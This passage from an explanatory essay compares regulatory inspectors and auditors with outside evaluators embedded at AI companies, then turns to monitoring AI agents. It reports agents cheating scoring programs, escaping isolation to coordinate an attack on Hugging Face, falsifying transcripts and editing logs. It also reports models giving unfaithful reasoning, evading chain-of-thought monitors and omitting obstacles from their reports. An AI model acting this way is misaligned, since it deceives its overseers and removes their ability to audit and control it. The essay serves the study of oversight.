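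More inspectors can check more equipment, but they may also find it easier to resist pressure. If checking more equipment were the whole explanation, minor violations should have risen too. The estimates for warnings and for orders to stop single pieces of equipment were positive but too imprecise to be evidence of an increase. The results therefore hint, but do not prove, that inspectors are more willing to impose an unpopular penalty when they work together.

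Muehlenbachs and colleagues argue that the regulator should send larger teams on fewer inspections. A lone inspector produced about 0.02 shut-ins per visit, and adding that person to another team would produce about twelve times as many. But the regulator must by law inspect every platform at least once a year, which limits how many visits it could drop. The argument also holds only if the extra shut-ins were justified. Fewer incidents followed inspections by larger teams, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish a large improvement from none.

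A second resident at a nuclear plant may provide some of the benefit of a team. But both residents get to know the same plant staff, so an inspector from another site who joins them for a week might notice more, though none of these studies tested that.

### Job hopes and local loyalties

American banks chartered by a state have two supervisors, a state agency and a federal one. Under a 1994 law, many of these banks alternate between them every 12 or 18 months. The calendar decides whose turn it is, so the federal examiners do not simply get the banks in worse condition. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this to compare the ratings that the two agencies gave the same bank. The sample consisted of banks with less than $10 billion in assets between 1996 and 2010, according to an article about an earlier version of the study, American Banker's *Are State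 Regulators Too Lax?*

Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly offset these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, which probably leaves the most room for judgement. States with relatively lenient examiners had more bank failures, and the individual banks treated most leniently were more likely to fail later. This suggests that state examiners delayed necessary corrections, rather than that federal examiners were too harsh.

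Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the "revolving door", the hope of a later job at a bank, as an explanation for the gap. Local unemployment mattered most, and state agencies also had less money and fewer skilled staff. The earlier 2012 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* named capture by the industry as a partial explanation, so the evidence on motives is less settled than the evidence for the gap.

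State examiners who go easy on a bank because they fear for local jobs do not quite fit any of the four mechanisms. They may never have met the bank's staff, and they may believe they are serving the public. Moving them to another bank in the same state would not make them stricter.

The study also shows that alternation can weaken oversight. Before the 1994 law, both agencies oversaw these banks in every period. Supervision became significantly more lenient when they began taking turns. Alternating between a strict and a lenient examiner is better than always having the lenient one, but worse than always having the strict one.

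### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Payment affected social auditors more than familiarity did. Short and colleagues found that audits paid for by the factory or its agent reported 8% fewer violations than audits paid for by the buyer (5.9 versus 6.5). The buyer nearly always decided who would pay, so factories with much to hide could rarely choose to hire their own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed the arrangement between industrial plants and their auditors. Under the existing system, plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. An auditor who reported that a plant broke the limits risked losing the plant's business. Auditors often reported emissions just below the legal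 limit when the true level was higher.

For a randomly chosen group of plants, the experiment changed several things at once:

- A random draw assigned the auditor, so a plant could not look for a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the fee, so an honest auditor no longer had to fear losing it.
- A separate team went back to measure a sample of the same plants' emissions, so a false or careless reading might come to light.

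Each change addresses a problem that the others don't. If auditors were randomly assigned and guaranteed their pay, but nobody repeated their measurements, they would have little reason to lie but also little reason to climb the chimney and take a proper reading. Second measurements alone would leave auditors dependent on the plant for next year's fee.

Auditors in the new system made far fewer false reports that plants met the limits, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The reduction matters because more honest reports are of little use if nobody acts on them. Since the plants were chosen at random, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of auditors who happened to work under different rules. But the experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed.

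These auditors visited plants but were not based at them, so the result is mainly about pay and assignment. The overseer already pays a government resident's salary, so a central pool would change little. The reform is more relevant to company employees who certify aircraft for the FAA, or to outside evaluators paid by an AI company.

An agency could also check residents' work by sending another inspector, without warning, to re-examine a random sample of equipment that the resident had recently passed. If it did this at many sites, it could measure the familiarity effect by comparing residents in their first year with those in their sixth. It could estimate habituation separately by asking residents privately whether they had known about the faults they left out, to distinguish faults they missed from faults they chose not to report.

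### How long an inspector should stay

The argument against rotating inspectors frequently is that they take time to learn a site, as nuclear resident inspectors told GAO. Muehlenbachs and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector who knows a platform's flaws and history may detect violations more easily. Managers of auditing companies told Short and colleagues that returning auditors can also work faster, which makes audits cheaper.

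In a second paper based on thousands of social audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that factories improved more when the monitoring programme took a cooperative approach, especially if the auditors were highly trained. Auditors can cooperate with a factory without the same person visiting every time, but cooperation is probably easier between people who know each other.

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects pull against each other. Suppose a new resident recognises half of the faults in view in the first year, three-quarters in the second and 90% from the third year on. The resident reports 90% of recognised faults in each of the first two years and 85% in the third. After that, the reporting rate falls either by ten percentage points a year or by five. The table gives the average share of visible faults that the resident reports over a whole tour:

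| Length of tour | Reporting falls quickly | Reporting falls slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 45% | 45% |
| 2 years | 56% | 56% |
| 3 years | 63% | 63% |
| 4 years | 64% | 65% |
| 5 years | 63% | 66% |
| 7 years | 58% | 64% |

The agency should replace the resident when the next year would be worse than the average year so far. That happens after four years if reporting falls quickly and after five if it falls slowly. In either case, a tour one year too long or too short makes little difference. Seven years, the NRC's limit in 2022, is six percentage points worse than the best tour if reporting falls quickly, but only about one point worse if it falls slowly. With a slow decline, seven years could be the better choice, because every move also costs money and may lead an inspector to resign. A one-year tour is a poor choice in both cases.

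The best tour length therefore depends on how quickly reporting falls, which these studies did not measure for residents. If familiarity reduced a resident's reporting by only the 4% that Short and colleagues found, longer tours would be better throughout the table. But a social auditor returns to a factory for a short visit, while a resident may spend a thousand working days at a plant. The effect could be many times larger for residents, or agencies could keep it small through close supervision.

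An agency with two residents at each site can avoid part of the trade-off by staggering their tours. If each stays for six years and one arrives three years after the other, the site always has one resident who has been there for less than three years and one who has been there for at least three.

### Which remedies have support

The evidence is best for combining independent pay, random assignment and second measurements, a package that improved reports and reduced pollution in a randomised experiment. The evidence on larger teams is also good, but it shows only that they impose more severe penalties. The evidence for rotation is weaker. The studies of factories and device plants both suggest that an inspector new to the site finds more problems, but neither assigned inspectors at random, and the banking study shows that the replacement's standards matter too.

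Agencies have to rely on judgement for much of the rest, because these studies give no basis for choosing between five-year and seven-year terms for residents and did not test bans on socialising with plant staff. They also offer little guidance on whether inspectors should have to wait before taking a job in the industry. Such a rule places little burden on the agency while the inspector works for it, though it may make the job harder to fill. None of these remedies would necessarily have helped at the New York Fed, where Beim found that managers weakened examiners' findings after the examiners had reported them.

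## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

AI companies mostly choose the outsiders who test their models, much as factories in Gujarat chose the auditors who measured their pollution. Until recently, these outsiders worked mostly from a distance, using models and documents that the company gave them. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, promised to take in embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside the company and have access to its internal systems. The embedded evaluator with the most access so far is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies what AI systems can do and what risks they pose.

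### What tests of a finished model miss

An outside test usually starts when a model is nearly ready for release. The company lets evaluators give the model questions and tasks, and the evaluators report what it can do and how it behaves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments similarly, as evaluations of models that confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence about them.

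These tests come too late to prevent harm from a model that the company already uses internally. METR argued in January 2025 that testing models just before public release is not enough because they can be dangerous earlier, according to METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications. The gap between training and release can be long. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one model in July 2026 and still had not released it when METR described it in November. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July during one of OpenAI's own tests.

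Tests of a finished model can also miss what it learned in training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the program checks only whether software written by the model passes its tests, the model may learn to cheat on the tests and hide it. An evaluator who questions the finished model may see no sign of this, especially if the model can distinguish an evaluation from real work. The evaluator may find the cheating if they can read the attempts that scored well in training.

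Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's new assessors, will examine. They concern "subversion", in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Each claim needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training tasks, scores and records of changes to the training |
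| Strong tests do not provoke subversion | The model itself |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Records of what the models did for the company's staff |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | The model's unedited reasoning and the company's monitoring systems |

An outsider with only the finished model could test the second claim and perhaps part of the fourth. The first and third concern past events inside the company, so the outsider would need the company's records.

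Evaluators gained this kind of access gradually. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning.

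METR also reviewed reports that companies wrote about themselves. In May METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim. A good reader can therefore find a weak argument without working on site, though METR also had some unpublished material. Facts that the company never wrote down are harder for a reader to notice.

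### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge that day. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said a few days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

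In private, however, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as of 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, whose story The Indian Express carried. By 8 October Anthropic appeared to have softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, only the removal of confidential information.

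The companies reasonably feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had not reached sensitive information.

However, some of the proposed precautions could have weakened the evaluations. One was to have company employees watch the evaluators. An engineer may answer differently when a manager is listening, whereas Soviet escorts at Votkinsk could not change the length of a missile stage by accompanying American inspectors. Another precaution would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but METR works with several developers, and there are probably too few experienced evaluators for each company to have its own. It would also limit comparisons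 between companies, which might have exposed JPMorgan's unusual trading earlier.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks (the risks that models pursue aims their developers did not intend). If a document surprises the METR employees, they can therefore ask the person who wrote it.

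METR isn't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Customer data is excluded for ordinary privacy reasons, but this means METR can't examine Claude's work for customers as closely as its work inside Anthropic. Excluding architecture, the internal design of a model, could matter more for safety, because some designs might let a model do more of its reasoning in numbers that people cannot read. An evaluator who doesn't know the design may not realise how much the written reasoning leaves out.

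Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. UA.News gives the same three off-limits subjects as examples of what Anthropic may redact. If those are the only ones, Anthropic will have few grounds for redacting an embarrassing finding as confidential. METR said its report would describe the scope and limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

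Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after the review. Limiting access at first makes sense when the company doesn't know an evaluator well, but it also gives a new evaluator a reason to write a gentle first report, since Anthropic decides who gets more access.

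Six people is also a small team. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argued that six people would struggle to read everything an employee can see while also designing their own tests. The OCC's much larger team at JPMorgan still overlooked the reports that mattered, so adding people would not be enough on its own. METR will probably learn more by investigating a few questions in depth.

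### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and Mowshowitz quotes the announcement at length. The assessors will get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on the assessment, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training).

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed that METR will also assess OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems, but will publish some of what it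 learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than outside assessment. Transluce, a research lab, may use only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Apollo has published its terms in some detail, so they are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic:

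| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams | Materials selected for four questions |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
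| Conversations with staff | The company encourages staff to share information | The company selects the staff |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined; METR can publicly question them | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |

Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the system's logs. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm it.

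The rule has some merit because an engineer can misremember, and publishing the mistake would be unfair to OpenAI. But it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate account out of the report. Apollo can say that the company declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions. This helps, though readers may have trouble telling whether the company declined to confirm a rumour or a serious failure.

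### Criticism of the OpenAI programme

Several critics argue that these terms fall short of the employee-like access that Altman promised. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI often approves the individual members of a team and the staff they may speak to. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's alignment assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these criticisms are based on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published.

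The limits on conversation may matter most. Assessors can have substantive discussions only with employees on an approved list, and must involve OpenAI's management before speaking to anyone else, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which relays reporting by NPR. They also cannot read Slack, the company's internal messaging service. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants learn of some problems from employees' allegations. An OpenAI employee with a similar concern could discuss it with assessors only if the employee was on the list or management knew about the conversation.

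Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who was the technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack, said the programme treats auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks. This is a fair description of Goodfire's role, but less so of METR's, because METR can choose what to look for within the training run.

OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. The lack of standards justifies beginning with a pilot, but it does less to justify terms narrower than those Anthropic had announced a month earlier, which OpenAI could have copied. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but he thinks it does not meet Altman's pledge and hopes it will lead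 to something that does.

### What METR learned about Anthropic's speed

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff used non-public company data to study how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research and development. If AI systems greatly speed up the creation of their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic says METR's study began well before its embedded evaluator programme and is separate from it, so the terms were different.

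Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic provided: test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys, headcounts, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on agreed subjects, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information because it was too sensitive.

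METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. One piece of evidence was an index combining scores from many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

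METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, estimating that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount. If half the time on a project goes to waiting for experiments, and AI makes the other half 12 times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster.

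### What the access added

The unreleased models made the acceleration easier to see. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump with Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed bank regulators in the spring. The newer internal models make that argument difficult. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, which Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to 1.9. The change is modest, and 1.7 is well within METR's confidence interval. The models may have had a bigger effect on METR's staff, who had not expected a substantial acceleration before they saw the data.

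METR could also compare the public and private versions of the same report. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

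The public sentence may well have been true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it gave readers the wrong impression of how close the company was, and they could not have discovered this from the public version alone. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

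Even so, much of this was document review with unusually good documents. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data and giving METR feedback. They probably understood the figures better than anyone else, and METR could partly check them against the interviews. But if Anthropic had wanted to mislead METR, it could have done so by choosing which data to compile. An evaluator with a company laptop is better placed because it can look up some of the figures without asking the people who produced them.

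The length of the work also mattered. METR's view of the possible bottlenecks to further progress changed several times as it received more detail, so a team that left after two weeks might have reached a different conclusion. After 11 weeks, METR had found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was still not confident in that conclusion.

METR can report a problem but cannot make Anthropic act on it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. Anthropic itself decides whether it has passed the threshold, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, promised a separate report on where the company stands against the policy.

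### Why the public saw so little evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

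Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish explained this more fully. He accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others a roadmap and so increase the risks that worry METR.

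METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. This reliance matters more because, according to METR, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same data might have concluded that the true figure was closer to 1.3, and nobody outside can test this.

McCandlish's safety argument seems right. If a method has doubled the speed of AI research, publishing it would probably lead other companies to copy it. But Anthropic would want to keep such a method secret even if it posed no danger, so the redactions are little evidence of whether safety was the main reason. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a finding of rapid progress may please some investors. This case therefore does not show how the company would treat a finding that threatened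 its revenue.

In its pilot with the four companies earlier in the year, by contrast, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what it noted in the report. That pilot examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. A company can let an evaluator describe a misbehaving agent without explaining how to build a better one, but research speed is harder to discuss without revealing how the company achieved it. The subject of an assessment may therefore matter at least as much as the evaluator's access in determining how much the public sees.

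A few other experts could read the full report in confidence and publish whether they agree, which would reduce the reliance on METR without giving the evidence to competitors. Mowshowitz instead wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Managed access like that used at missile factories would be harder to arrange, because no single measurement is enough to establish how fast research is going.

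### Who chooses and pays

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. It relies on donations, and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It therefore has less financial reason to avoid offending a company than an auditor who depends on that company's fees.

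Donations give METR a source of money other than the companies it evaluates, as the central pool did for auditors in the Gujarat experiment. But METR still depends on companies for access to the most advanced models, and the two companies choose their own evaluators. Assigning evaluators at random, as the experiment did with auditors, would be difficult with so few qualified evaluators, but a government agency or an independent body could at least choose from a list of them. A second evaluator could also repeat part of METR's work.

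Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. In September Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is to evaluate models, run adversarial tests and check whether models behave as intended. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture the previous December, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's business. Faculty may be honest, but Anthropic could have avoided doubts about its independence by starting with an evaluator whose parent company did not sell services built on Claude.

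Goodfire's position is less clear. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't sold. The prospect of a sale could still give an evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with a potential buyer, much like the reason the offshore inspector had when he inspected his future employer's platforms.

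### What the law can compel

Embedded evaluators have seen more of the companies' work than most legal powers would guarantee. Under Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to hand over documents and information. Article 92 lets the Commission, or independent experts it appoints, evaluate the model when the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or when the aim is to investigate serious risks across the EU. For these evaluations, the Commission can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code.

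Article 92 therefore allows some direct observation, but mainly of the model. Neither article expressly gives evaluators the right to work inside the company or to watch a training run as it happens. The Act also focuses on models that providers place on the European market, so it is less clear how far these powers extend to models that a company uses only internally.

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, relies mostly on documents. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. It also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, so they can raise concerns without relying on a list of approved contacts.

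| Source of access | What the overseer can get | Sight of the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Documents and information | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The model, including source code | Partial |
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, incident reports and risk summaries | No |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Internal systems and conversations with staff | Yes, within agreed limits |
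| OpenAI's agreement with Apollo | Selected models, records and staff | Partial |

Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to independent evaluations in the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September. OpenAI presents its four agreements as a way of keeping its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz considers that plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge from earlier that month. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms can satisfy the accord, so it does little to settle how much an evaluator should see.

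Congress could set a firmer standard, and the companies are trying to influence it. Anthropic shared a draft bill, a variation on the proposed Frontier Act. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the draft was stronger than that act in some ways and weaker in others, and would have overridden a good deal of state law. Anthropic's advice is useful because it knows more about its systems than most legislators do, but it also has an interest in how much its overseers can see and publish.

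A federal law could keep METR's arrangement with Anthropic and also give a government agency the right to read an evaluator's unredacted report and to question its authors and the company's staff in private. The agency could then judge whether redactions like those in November were justified, without making the methods behind the acceleration public. It would need experts who can understand the evidence, and security good enough to prevent the leaks that companies fear.

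## What watching an AI delegate's own work would require

An evaluator embedded at an AI company mostly watches the people who build a model. A hospital that lets an AI system pay its suppliers also needs to know what the system did with each invoice. Such a system is an AI delegate, which acts with authority that people or an institution have given it. The company and the delegate need separate checks, because reviewing a model's training may not show what happened to a misdirected payment, and a record of the payment would not explain how training led to the mistake. METR's proposed method for investigating serious incidents covers both, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Investigators would read transcripts, which record an AI system's inputs, written reasoning, tool use and outputs during a task. They would also interview employees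 and study the training conditions.

Most people who use a delegate see only its own account of the work, which has the same weakness as a company's maintenance log because the party being overseen wrote it. OpenAI dropped the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model partly because the model did not tell users accurately enough what work it had done, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI found the next version more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, according to the safety report quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A delegate's report that it paid 95 invoices may be true, but the hospital also needs to know about the five it could not pay.

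### The Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful example because outsiders tried to work out what the AI agents had done. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit specified flaws in software. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to fool the program scoring their work. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate on a message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

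Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI's staff supplied it. What they could conclude changed a lot between visits:

| Visit | Transcripts available | Result |
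|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Too little time with the full message board to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | Evidence that these covered only a minority of the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Nearly complete coverage, and the discovery that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators found the gap by picking random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated this check on about 300 messages about the attack and could trace only a quarter of them to the 285 transcripts. For the third visit, it searched for any agent that had used the board. The investigators then took 100 random messages, traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them, and found a likely author for six more.

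METR describes OpenAI as very forthcoming, so the gap probably came from a poor search rather than an attempt to hide anything. But if the investigators had stopped after the first visit, they would have seen less than a third of the attack. They could measure the gap only because they had the message board as a second source.

### A complete record that the AI cannot edit

Software can store each command an AI delegate issues and each reply it receives, so an overseer could in principle have a complete record of the delegate's work, which nobody can have for every worker in a factory. The record counts as direct observation only if the delegate cannot edit it.

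The agents at OpenAI could reach some logs inside their own workspaces, and often edited them. This did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. But some agents corrupted what went into the transcripts, making them show one command when the computer had run another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones, which would be harder to spot.

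Storing the log where an agent can't reach it is therefore not enough if the agent can tamper with the equipment that supplies the log's data, as a fishing crew can by dirtying a camera lens. The overseer also needs records from the other party to each transaction. For the hospital's delegate, these could be the bank's list of payments and the suppliers' receipts. At JPMorgan, trading partners' prices served the same purpose.

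Some of the gaps had ordinary causes. When the agents' computers reset, recent parts of their transcripts disappeared. The investigators estimated that resets erased the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from clues such as an agent looking up the date. In tests, nine in ten estimates were within about a minute, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An overseer could avoid much of this work by requiring in advance that every entry have a time and that a copy be stored outside the agent's computer before any reset.

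A full record also exposes the people a delegate serves. The hospital's transcripts might contain patients' names and diagnoses. Managed access could help, for instance by hiding the names while leaving the amounts, dates and approvals that a reviewer needs.

### Written reasoning and what it leaves out

Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This can give a reviewer a record of why a model took a shortcut, which a factory inspector rarely gets for a worker. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' actions would have been enough to show that they broke in, but their reasoning also showed that many of them had recognised the attack as outside their task. One carried on, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Greenblatt wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without this reasoning, according to Infobae's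 *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

The written steps do not always include what influenced a decision. In April 2025 Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, and the models often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning the hint.

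Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. The test therefore probably exaggerates how often reasoning misleads, and both of its models are now old. Even so, a reviewer cannot expect to find every influence in the text.

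Written reasoning may also become less useful. In July 2025, researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other institutions called it a valuable but possibly fragile way to oversee AI (Crouse 2025, *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*). OpenAI has since acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Some of the model's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning (Financial Express, *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*). OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz expects that monitoring written reasoning will soon have little value in the cases that matter most, though he accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch some sabotage attempts.

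For now, an agent's written reasoning is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If an agent writes that an action is forbidden and then takes it, the reviewer has good evidence of a fault. If it writes nothing suspicious, the reviewer still has to check what it did.

### Internal computation

A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between reading its input and producing each word. It computes them whether or not it writes down any reasoning, so they could help overseers see thinking that transcripts leave out. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations represent.

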